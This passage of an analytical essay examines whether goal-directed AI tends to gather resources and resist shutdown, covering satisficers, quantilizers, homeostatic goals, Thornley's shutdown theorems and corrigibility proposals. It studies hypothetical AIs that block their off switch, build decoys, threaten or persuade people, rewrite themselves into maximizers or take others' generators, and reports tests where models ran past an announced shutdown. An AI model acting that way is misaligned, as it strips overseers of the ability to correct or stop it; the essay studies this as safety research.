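In their conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky about a planner that only writes plans down for humans to look at. Yudkowsky replied that this alone makes little difference. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it hardly matters whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email. Ngo then suggested a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system might be less dangerous, but said it was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous kind, because someone could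 give it a description of the actual world as its hypothetical problem without changing anything inside it.

Yudkowsky's example is persuasive when the person in the middle can't understand the plan. Someone who retypes a DNA sequence adds no judgment, but someone who reads "take the fuel from the truck" can refuse. Ngo similarly proposed training planners that give only a short, broad description of a plan and leave the details to people. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how powerful a search was needed to find the plan. A short plan found by a very powerful search might depend on facts that its readers don't know.

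Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related objection to Soares's 2023 essay. A system may be good at working out which action would produce the most of some outcome without wanting that outcome, even in Soares's behavioral sense. The same system may answer just as well when asked about a different outcome. Christiano thought the usual arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to control what a system aims for, whereas here people control it by choosing the question.

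The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a language model connected to a program that repeatedly prompts it and acts on its answers does want things in Soares's sense. Whether people can see and control what it wants is a separate question. Kokotajlo agreed that a system that wanted only what its instructions specified would be very safe.

The furnace never orders oil on its own, but it can be part of a system that does. Suppose someone connects it to a language model and a program that prompts the model every hour with "What should we do to keep this house warm until spring?" and carries out the answer. If the answer is "order 300 gallons", the program orders the oil. Even if the model has no lasting interest in the house, the model, program and furnace together are a steerer that gathers resources. This steerer is also highly retargetable, because anyone who can edit the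 question can give it a new target.

A system that keeps a house warm by asking a model what to do will resist a change to the question only if one of the model's answers leads it to. Two models could both keep the house warm all winter but differ in how they respond to such a change. One might recommend locking the keyboard, because an edited question could leave the house cold. The other might accept that the user is entitled to change the question.

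Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested a way to make the more cooperative answers more likely. A company that wants an AI to carry out a six-month project could have people rate its work one hour at a time, according to how good each action looks for the project. The AI would learn to take actions that its reviewers approve of and might never care how the project ends. Greenblatt compared this to a short-sighted employee whose manager thinks about the long term. Someone objected that employees do want to satisfy their managers. Greenblatt agreed, but doubted that this desire has to extend very far into the future. The method could make the AI less effective, because reviewers will sometimes reject a good action whose benefits they can't yet see.

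### Mathematics in 2026

AI has since solved one of the problems on Ngo's list. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

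Two months earlier, OpenAI had solved another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. Scientific American reported that one of the company's unreleased models had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, have a fatal flaw. It was only the second time anyone had solved one of the seven problems.

These results count against the view that solving any problem too hard for the best human experts requires a search that also finds strategies for gaining power. The commenter who told Ngo that trickiness and entanglement both matter had guessed that a safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the problem is so isolated from the real world. Ngo had expected AI to become far better than humans at proving theorems without having goals about the outside world. The published proofs are consistent with this,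 although a proof doesn't record everything an AI tried while looking for it.

Yudkowsky had also told Ngo, in 2021, that an AI could plausibly produce superhuman formal proofs without being much of an agent, and that it would be a lot easier to build than one that could do something like engineer nanomachines. So the proofs alone can't settle their disagreement. But Yudkowsky had pictured a fairly shallow specialist that memorized patterns from huge numbers of proofs, and Ngo had pictured a mind that perhaps understood only mathematics and some other sciences. Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about almost anything. This fits Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars better than Ngo's hope for specialists, though Claude's range of abilities doesn't show that it has broad ambitions.

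Mathematicians do pursue intermediate goals, as Yudkowsky stressed. They prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and a useful lemma is a resource much as an extra rook is. Such detours can be useful. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a longstanding result about how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function obey it. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios, in *AI is changing math* (2026), that this was "interesting mathematical research, as opposed to just solving specific problems". All of these intermediate goals were within mathematics.

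Computing power is the obvious outside resource. More of it probably helps with hard proofs, which fits the usefulness claim, but the companies that ran the models had already supplied it, so the proofs hardly test the pursuit claim. An agent with too little computing power and some way of getting more would be a better test.

Gillen and Barnett counted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among their examples of large-scale novel science. After the Riemann proof, a commenter told them they had been wrong to treat AI that does novel science as dangerous in general, since the AIs involved had behaved well as far as anyone could tell. This is a fair criticism of the breadth of their claim. The Riemann proof has most of the features they gave for a hard task, including a vast number of possible approaches and a need for new ideas, but it lacks others that would make interfering with people useful.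 Prime numbers don't change in response to a proof attempt, and no competitor can make a lemma false. A computer can also check the finished proof, so an AI would gain nothing by persuading a referee to accept a bad one.

People also did some of the replanning. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The single-prompt results are better evidence that AI can get through a long argument without help. In the work on the Riemann proof, the person could change direction at any point, so it is better evidence about what a person and an AI can do together.

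Curing cancer would involve different steps, such as recruiting patients, buying equipment, persuading regulators and deciding what to do when a trial goes badly. Money and influence would help with nearly all of these, and an honest report of a side effect might delay the project. The mathematical results provide almost no evidence about what an AI would do in this position, especially if it could act without asking anyone.

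### The forecasts of 2023

In 2023, Soares described success at long tasks and wanting things as two aspects of the same fact. AI systems of the time were bad at long projects and didn't seem to want much, and he expected both to change together. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When a program fails a test, they read the error message and try something else. As Soares predicted, they want things more than earlier systems did, in his behavioral sense of wanting.

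Soares's critics had not denied this. Christiano said that language-model agents already worked around obstacles in 2023, and that their steady progress on longer tasks should count as evidence about Soares's view. He accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". In the behavioral sense, a system that completes long tasks wants something almost by definition, but this doesn't imply that it has a goal of its own that would survive a change of instructions.

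Christiano also asked for an example of something that AI couldn't do before it wanted things. Another commenter offered a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere. Engineers would train a model only on text from before 1990, or remove later discussions of AI safety, and ask it what a superintelligent machine should do. Soares doubted that the next generation of models would discover on their own the difficulties that later writers found in that question. The Riemann proof is a different test, but it bears on his underlying doubt about whether AI could have deep ideas that it hadn't read, because nobody had written a proof of the hypothesis for Claude to copy.

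One participant gave a 70% chance that by December 2025, AI could write novels that readers would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If so, they were 85% confident that an AI as "tool-like" as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could do it. The first forecast has a clear test, but only the second bears on Soares's claim, and the participant admitted to having no agreed way of measuring how tool-like a system is.

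The same participant expected most of an agent's persistence to come from the program around the language model, which would prompt it to plan, criticize its work and try again. Greenblatt thought this would keep the risk low as long as people wrote those instructions and understood them, but warned that heavy training by trial and error could change this. Companies now reward models for completing long tasks, so more of the persistence probably comes from the models themselves. Greenblatt's reassurance is weaker for these systems than for the agents of 2023.

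Agents that "want" a target in either sense might finish a long project equally well, but a researcher could tell them apart by changing their instructions halfway through. If an agent drops the old target and works just as hard on the new one, it fits Christiano's description. If it keeps working toward the old target or tries to prevent the change, it has the kind of goal that worries Soares.

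## Do satisficers and other limited steerers escape?

Herbert Simon's satisficer stops searching once an option meets its aspiration level, which Simon expected to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they aren't. This stopping rule doesn't directly limit how many resources the chosen plan uses up, though an agent that only has to do well enough seems to have less reason to gather resources than one that has to do as well as possible.

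Other limits might keep a steerer from gathering resources and resisting shutdown. It could have a target it can finish, a penalty for effort, a deadline, or a narrow field in which it can act.

### Generators for one night

Suppose a machine has to keep a refrigerator full of vaccines cold through one night without mains power. It can install up to fifty backup generators. Each fails one night in ten, independently of the others, and one working generator is enough. With n generators, the chance of success is

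P(n) = 1 − 0.1ⁿ

| Generators | Chance of success | Gain from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |

A maximizer whose only goal is success installs all fifty generators, and would install more if it could, because each one still helps, though only a tenth as much as the one before. The machine can finish its target, since the job ends in the morning. That limits how long it gathers generators, but not how many it installs before then.

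Now suppose each generator lowers the machine's score by 0.01, on a scale where success is worth 1. The second generator adds more to the expected score than this penalty takes away, but the third doesn't, so the machine stops at two. If the penalty were a hundred times smaller, it would stop at four. Even a very small penalty therefore makes a large difference, and a sensible maximizer would count other drawbacks too. *In Praise of Maximizing* (David Althaus, 2015) points out that rational maximizers take opportunity costs into account, including those of thinking for longer. But the machine counts only what its score includes. If its score falls for each generator it has but not for stealing, it may take both generators from the hospital next door.

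A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 needs only two generators, but it will accept any of the 49 plans that install between two and fifty. If it considers small plans first, it will install two. If it picks at random among the acceptable plans, it will install 26 on average and has only about a 2% chance of choosing two. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about satisficers assumes this kind of random choice.

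A machine that can only start and stop three generators already wired to the refrigerator will never use a fourth, whatever its goal. If all three fail, it can't keep the refrigerator running. The limit also lasts only while the machine's actions affect nothing beyond the generators and the refrigerator, and an engineer who lets it order spare parts online may accidentally remove the limit.

### Endless checking and the milk errand

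Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a maximizer with a modest goal has reason to keep gathering resources. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. After making them, it still can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it has a reason to count again, build better instruments and gather resources for both. Stuart Armstrong, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), likewise expects a maximizer with a capped goal to "obsessively count" the paperclips it already has.

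Bostrom also discussed an AI that calculates digits of π. In a passage Gallow quotes, he expected it to have reason in many situations to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources". That goal has no end, and more computers produce more digits. If the goal is instead to make a million paperclips, extra resources can only make success more certain.

The same arithmetic applies to checking as to the generators. If each recount misses an error one time in ten, independently of the others, ten recounts reduce the chance of an unnoticed error to at most one in ten billion. Another recount can't improve the AI's chance of success by more than that. The AI will still do it if nothing else matters to it, but will stop if it cares even slightly about the electricity. So the argument depends on the unstated premise that any gain in certainty, however small, is worth the resources it uses. This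 is true for an agent that cares about only one goal, but it doesn't follow from an agent being reliable or intelligent.

Diminishing returns from one resource may also lead a maximizer to seek another. Suppose all the generators draw on the same tank, and there is one chance in a thousand that the fuel is dirty. With four generators, dirty fuel is already ten times as likely as all four breaking down separately. A maximizer that loses nothing by taking precautions would test the fuel, then look for the next most likely problem, and so on. A maximizer that loses 0.01 for each precaution wouldn't test the fuel.

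Gallow's machine that fetches milk as soon as possible needs no such second concern, because delay counts against its only goal. The generators can work the same way. If the machine must fetch them all before switching any on, and each trip carries a 5% risk that the vaccines spoil, the chance of success becomes

0.95ⁿ × (1 − 0.1ⁿ)

The probability of success is 0.855 with one generator, 0.893 with two and 0.857 with three. A pure maximizer stops at two here because a third would make success less likely, so the claim that another generator would be useful is false at that point. In the satisficer's case the claim is true, since a third generator would still help, but the satisficer may not pursue it.

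Deadlines don't always restrain a machine, though. It may take the nearest generator without checking who owns it if it has little time. A deadline ten years away gives it plenty of time to accumulate resources.

### Can a satisficer stay one?

Armstrong doubts that a satisficer able to rewrite itself will remain a satisficer. Let U be the quantity it cares about. A maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So unless other agents punish maximizers,

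E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

A satisficer looking for an acceptable plan could rewrite itself as a maximizer and let the maximizer work out the details. This may be the easiest way to meet its threshold if rewriting itself is easy and working out a detailed plan is hard. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless their designers have ruled out such tricks very thoroughly.

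The argument supports less than its title suggests. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 could install two generators or build a maximizer, and it has no preference between them because both plans are acceptable. When a reader objected that a contented satisficer would stay as it was, Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the threshold, whereas staying a satisficer might not. This means a satisficer could rewrite itself, but it has no reason to choose that when a simpler plan would also meet the threshold. How often it would rewrite itself depends on the order in which it considers plans, or on how it picks among acceptable ones.

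A reader named BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer seems to have to rewrite itself to meet its threshold. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine expected paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. She knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her threshold, so her expected prize is (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9, so Sally can meet her threshold only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

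Armstrong added this example to the essay. But Sally could also decide in advance to refuse the nine paperclips and keep satisficing for the rest of her life. A satisficer that chooses a strategy for the whole game and sticks to it does this without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent already behaves like a maximizer. That is right when only the best strategy is good enough, but when several are, as with the generators, the agent can still choose among them.

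The definition of meeting a threshold also matters. A gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so an agent that requires an expected yield of nine would accept it. Another reader proposed giving no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth. An agent that maximizes this capped amount turns down the gamble and makes nine paperclips, but like other maximizers with capped goals, it keeps counting them to become more certain that it has nine.

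Even if a satisficer never creates a maximizer, one reader observed, it might build a helper that keeps gathering resources after the satisficer has reached its threshold. Suppose the vaccine machine starts a program that orders a generator every hour, with no stopping condition. Two generators are enough for the machine to reach its threshold, but the orders continue after they arrive. Armstrong considered requiring the agent to keep its expected success above the threshold once it got there, but thought it would respond by immediately blinding itself or turning itself off so that no bad news could lower its estimate.

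Satisficing reduces performance only slightly here, since two generators already succeed 99% of the time. To make a satisficer reliably limited, designers would have to add a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, such as preferring those that use the fewest resources and change the least.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed such a rule while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer, an agent that follows this rule, starts with a base distribution over actions, which might be the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

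Suppose people asked to protect the vaccines would make the choices in the second column below. The other columns show the choices of quantilizers with q = 0.1 and q = 0.01.

| Plan | People | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Two generators | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Three generators | 9% | 90% | 0 |
| Four generators | 0.99% | 9.9% | 99% |
| Steal fifty from a hospital | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
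| Average chance of success | 94.6% | 99.91% | 99.99% |

A maximizer with no other concerns would steal the fifty generators every time. The first quantilizer does so once in a thousand nights and still protects the vaccines far better than people do.

The limit on theft holds for any action. A quantilizer redistributes probability within a fraction q of the base distribution, so it can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as before:

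Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Here D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, and Q(a) is the quantilizer's. Multiplying both sides by the harm the action does, and adding up over all actions, gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from the base distribution) / q

If the theft does 1,000 units of harm and nothing else does any, people cause 0.1 units of harm on average, the first quantilizer causes 1 and the second causes 10. The bound holds even if nobody specifies what the harm is, as long as it is never negative. Taylor also proved that no strategy with as good a guarantee of this kind gets higher expected utility.

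A quantilizer weakens the pursuit claim but not the usefulness claim. Fifty generators would still help, but the machine rarely pursues them, because people rarely do. This protection shrinks as the task becomes more ambitious. If only one plan in a million would work, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to choose it reliably, and the bound then allows a million times the harm people would do. A quantilizer cannot choose a plan that people would never choose.

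MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Across a thousand separate nights, the first quantilizer has about a 63% chance of committing at least one theft, compared with under 10% for people. The problem is worse when steps depend on each other. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer that chooses each of ten steps separately can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely, compared with at most ten times if it chooses the whole plan at once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version that chooses a policy for a series of decisions, with an unknown penalty in place of the unknown harm.

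*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the method on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so a reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers and nudged the table to keep it there. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate only the human demonstrations that scored best on the stated reward.

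In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard than the learner that maximized the stated reward. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Taylor's guarantee applied in theory only to the pinball task. But it assumes that the quantilizer knows the base distribution exactly, and Carey's quantilizers had only a few hundred to a few thousand examples of it.

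Armstrong's objection is weaker against quantilizers than against satisficers. Handing the job to a maximizer may be a good way to clear a threshold, but it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most ten times as likely to take an action as the people in its base distribution. If they would hand the job to a maximizer once in a million times, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. The same bound applies to rewriting itself. But the bound only helps if delegation is rare among those people. If a fifth of them would hand the job to an automated optimizer, the bound is 0.2 ÷ 0.1, or 200%, which places no limit on how often the quantilizer does the same.

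### Aiming for a range

Another approach gives the agent an upper limit as well as a lower one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that tracks several quantities without trying to maximize any of them. The user specifies an *aspiration set*, the range of acceptable expected totals. One example is buying ten apples or oranges in all, for at most one euro each.

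At each step, the agent proposes an action, using whatever safety rules its designers prefer. If that action would push an expected total outside the range, the agent randomizes between it and an action that pushes the total back. It then works out what range to aim for from the next state onward, so that the original aspiration remains achievable. Dima and colleagues prove that this always works if the aspiration was achievable at the start. The proof requires a known, finite environment that never returns to an earlier state.

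For the vaccines, the user might ask for at least a 95% chance of success and an average of two to three generators. Installing two satisfies this and installing fifty doesn't. But the agent could also install two generators 47 times out of 48 and fifty the other time, since

(47 × 2 + 50) ÷ 48 = 3

A guarantee about averages allows occasional extremes. Dima and colleagues suggest extra rules to discourage them, such as preferring actions that keep the variance of the totals low.

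One of Dima and colleagues' safety rules discourages an agent from keeping its options open. They define an agent's *disordering potential* as the greatest unpredictability it could cause from its present position, measured as the entropy of everything that might happen next. If the agent could bring about any of eight futures, each with certainty, its disordering potential is 3 bits. With 1,024 such futures, it would be 10 bits. An agent following this rule tends to avoid positions from which it could cause much disorder, deliberately or through a fault. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any such measure outright, because an extreme attempt to be safe could also have strange results. Instead, they would let the measures influence a partly random choice.

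If the user sets an upper limit on generators, gathering more than that no longer serves the target, so the usefulness claim fails beyond that point. But the limit covers only the quantities the user listed, so an agent restricted to three generators could still build a fence or buy the fuel depot if neither counts toward any total. The agent also gives up results better than the range allows, which is a loss if the user set the range too low.

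The design resists one of Armstrong's routes, in which the agent hands over to a maximizer. Some satisficers accept anything above a threshold, but as this agent lowers and narrows its later ranges, it rules out the highest achievable totals in more situations. In those situations, a maximizer of one of the totals would miss the range. A different kind of helper could hit the range exactly and still do damage that none of the totals measures. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps following the algorithm, so it doesn't cover an agent that switches to another one.

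### Enough of several things

Living bodies keep many quantities within limits, such as temperature and water content, and too much can be as harmful as too little. Roland Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes building AI goals on the same principle, known as *homeostasis*. Each objective has a target level, and the agent tries to keep a combined penalty small:

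penalty = w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + …

The x's are the current levels, the t's are the targets, and the w's are weights for their importance. With equal weights, missing one target by 10 gives a penalty of 100, while missing ten targets by 1 each gives a penalty of only 10. The agent therefore does better by correcting the level furthest from its target than by perfecting one that is nearly right. Pihlakas expects the agent to rest once every level is close to its target, until something changes.

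Homeostasis makes an excess of the regulated quantity useless or harmful, but additional means of regulating it can still help. Cooling a vaccine refrigerator below 5°C has no benefit and eventually freezes the vaccines, while a third generator still raises the chance that it stays at 5°C. Pihlakas accepts that aims such as accumulating money or guarding against future risks may remain unbounded, and suggests giving them diminishing returns so that they can't crowd out everything else. He recommends the same for safety checks, because an AI with an absolute safety rule might use the entire universe's resources to confirm that it was safe. Bostrom's example of endless counting has the same problem, and putting a finite value on certainty solves it in both cases.

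The agent gives up some performance on each objective, and its targets have to be chosen so that it can reach them all together. Pihlakas warns that a target it can never reach might take up all its effort, since that target would always be the furthest from being met. Some targets may have to be abandoned.

A discussion under Pihlakas's essay considers a helper that builds walls for a homeostatic agent. A well-designed helper would improve the walls further only after the agent's other needs had received enough attention, and would take account of any damage to those needs. But the agent may not build a helper like this. According to the discussion, it only "might potentially care" about side effects before launching its helper. The penalty formula also doesn't prevent an agent from rewriting itself if a different design would keep the penalty lower.

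*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can follow homeostatic goals. It used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each ten times per task, with 100 steps per run. In the simplest task, a model had to keep one level near its target while random changes moved the level up and down. At each step, the model saw its previous results, including a penalty for going too far in either direction, and chose how much to add. Both models mostly succeeded.

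With two independent levels to regulate, both models sometimes drove one of them far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to target for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one that was already too high, and that level ended 227 units above its target of 100. In another run, it raised the amount it added at almost every step, from 15 to eventually 325, and the level finished nearly 11,000 units too high. Near the end, it was receiving a reward of 325 for consumption and a penalty of about 110,000 for excess. The penalty appeared in its instructions and in the results it received at every step.

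Another task rewarded the models for building up two totals evenly, with diminishing returns on each. Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its ten units per step between them, but from step 11 to step 100 it gave all ten to the same total. Explicitly telling the models to balance the totals helped, but some runs still failed.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimization, but they don't claim to know the cause. One explanation they offer is that the models began to copy the pattern of their own recent answers. A sequence that rises by five each time fits that explanation well. They published examples of the failures but not overall rates, so we can't tell how common the failures were. Newer models may do better.

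The runaway behavior also wasn't instrumental convergence, because a steerer gathers resources that help it reach its target, and adding more made these models worse at reaching theirs. In the failed runs, the models stopped being reliable steerers, sometimes only after dozens of steps. A model can stay within a limit for 40 steps and then drift far past it, so a designer who wants a limited steerer has to check that the system keeps to its limits over a long run.

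## When does a steerer have reason to avoid being switched off?

A modest target limits how much a steerer gathers, but it doesn't determine how the steerer responds to an off switch. A vaccine machine that gathers only two generators still fails if someone switches it off before the power goes out.

### Five conditions

Suppose a delivery robot has a 0.9 chance of getting a parcel to the weather station if it keeps running and no chance if it is switched off. The chance that its owner will switch it off on the way is 0.5, so its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it could cut the chance of shutdown to 0.1, perhaps by taking a road its owner can't reach, its chance of success would rise to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

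In general, let s be the chance of shutdown, r the chance of success if the system keeps running, and o the chance that the target comes about anyway if it is off. Then

chance of success = (1 − s)r + so

Avoiding shutdown helps only if r is greater than o. Suppose the owner would replace the robot with a newer one that succeeds 95% of the time, so o is 0.95. Cutting the chance of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1 would now lower the chance that the parcel arrives from 0.925 to 0.905. If the parcel has already arrived, r and o are both 1, and shutdown makes no difference to the target.

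A steerer has a reason to avoid shutdown, and some way of acting on it, only if five conditions hold together:

| Condition | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| The target still lies ahead when the shutdown would come | The parcel has already arrived |
| Nobody else would reach the target instead | The owner has a better robot ready |
| The system represents the switch, or events that lead to its use | A thermostat senses only the temperature |
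| The system can affect whether someone uses the switch | The switch is in a locked room, and the robot can't contact anyone |
| Accepting shutdown is not part of the target | The robot's task is to deliver the parcel unless its owner calls it off |

The condition about successors depends on exactly what the target is. A robot can leave a delivery to a replacement if its target is for the parcel to arrive, but not if its target is to be the one that delivers it.

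MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, plays extremely well without meeting these conditions. Thornley (2024) points out in *The shutdown problem* that we can be fairly confident that it doesn't know people could shut it down and that it couldn't stop them. Whether it shuts down therefore depends only on what people want.

A system can also be hard to stop without having any reason to avoid shutdown, like the computing service that restarts interrupted jobs.

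### Thornley's theorem

Thornley considers an agent that knows about its shutdown button and can interfere with it. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. For the delivery robot, these options might make the chance of a press 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, respectively. They change only how likely a press is, not what happens if the button is pressed or what happens if it isn't.

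The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each option by what it predicts would follow.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind when probability shifts from one to the other.
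- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y, and the reverse also holds.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. Because the agent doesn't mind interfering, its three options differ only in how likely they make a press. For an agent that prefers the button unpressed, preventing a press makes the outcome it prefers more likely.

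Unlike the theorems that count relabelings, this result is about an agent with particular preferences. It also doesn't require the agent to maximize expected utility. But Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one, which excludes many satisficers. For example, a robot that accepts any plan with at least a 40% chance of success may leave the button alone if doing so gives it a 45% chance.

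Thornley's other two theorems are about how often a useful agent will care whether its shutdown button is pressed, and how much it will give up to control the button. Imagine an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when two lives are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can compare every pair, and its preferences are transitive and don't depend on its other options, it can lack a preference in at most six pairs, so in at least 30 it prefers either the short life or the long one.

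Patience makes such an agent willing to give something up now for an outcome it prefers later. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. Thornley shows that it would then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. So we can't rely on the sacrifice to deter it from interfering. However, the example assumes that the interference works, and a high enough risk of failure could still make the attempt not worthwhile.

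### When someone asks it to stop

Thorstad replies with an example about his dog, which picks something up on a walk and would rather eat it than drop it. Once Thorstad tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it, and does. The two preferences don't conflict, because the dog has the second only after being told. Thornley's theorem covers only the first kind of preference, since it describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down.

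An urgent request to stop gives an agent evidence that carrying on could end badly, so an agent that wants to avoid that may now prefer to be off. The request can also matter to the agent in itself. An agent that cares about people's wishes can be indifferent to interfering with its button in general and still object to doing so after someone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's point about wishes therefore contradicts Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't mind interfering.

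Neither change helps if the agent cares only about its parcel. To that robot, a request means mainly that someone is more likely to press the button. If the chance of a press rises to 0.9, the robot's chance of success falls to 0.09, so it has more to gain by blocking the switch. Thorstad accepts that the theorem would still matter for agents that care little about human wishes, but he thinks anyone who expects such agents has to argue for that separately. He gives his dog as an example of an agent that sometimes disobeys him without being dangerous to him.

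Thornley considered training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button and found this unreliable. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn to avoid only that, and could still build a decoy, make threats or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from interfering when it had unusually much to gain. Thorstad answers that designers would need to teach this specific dislike only if the agent were otherwise inclined to resist shutdown. In tests he reviews, some current models continued past an announced shutdown, and clearer instructions largely removed this behavior.

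### Designs that would leave the switch alone

Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. A corrigible delivery robot might get past snow, closed roads and a flat tire, yet stop whenever its owner pressed its off switch. It would be a stronger counterexample than a thermostat to the claim that reliably reaching a target implies resisting shutdown, because it would have information about its switch and be able to keep people from pressing it.

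The obvious design, which counts shutdown as success, can give the robot a reason to cause shutdown. If a press of the button is worth 1 and carrying on gives a 0.9 chance of an arrival worth 1, the robot does better when someone presses the button, and Thornley's theorem predicts that it will try to cause a press. To avoid this, Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that keeps the two outcomes equal in value, so a press here would be worth 0.9. If the robot discovers a shortcut that raises its chance of arriving to 0.95, the value of a press has to rise to 0.95 too. The correction therefore rejects the assumption that preferences don't depend on the available options. An agent that is indifferent to its switch also has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks.

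Byrnes would have an AI score each plan both on its result and on whether people remain in control during it. Scoring only the end state wouldn't capture the second criterion, since an AI could seize control now and hand it back later. An AI with this preference cares whether it interferes with its shutdown button, whereas Thornley's theorem assumes it is indifferent. Byrnes accepts that an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them. A harder problem is that a strong planner may find plans that fit its idea of people being in control without really leaving them in control.

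#### No preference between longer and shorter lives

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. For example, an agent might prefer delivering a parcel to not delivering it in an hour-long life, and likewise in a day-long life, but have no preference between any hour-long life and any day-long one. Such preferences violate completeness, which Thornley's argument about the 36 pairs assumes. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is.

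The delivery robot ignores the gain from 0.45 to 0.81 because all of it comes from making a longer life more likely. If blocking the switch takes time and lowers the robot's chance of success in a longer life from 0.9 to 0.89, the robot leaves the switch alone. If blocking the switch has no drawback, the robot has no reason to prefer either blocking it or leaving it alone.

Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up too much. He describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in simple grid games where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to choose at random between shorter and longer games and to collect nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary maximizer gets 100. Thorstad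 compares this to a man who evades taxes because he'll be richer that way whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that paying affects whether he goes to jail.

The loss could also make a steerer less robust. If a flat battery counts as the end of a life, the delivery robot would have no reason to recharge in order to keep going. Designers would want it to ignore the chance that people will shut it down, but not the chance that it will break down.

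#### Shutdown as the goal

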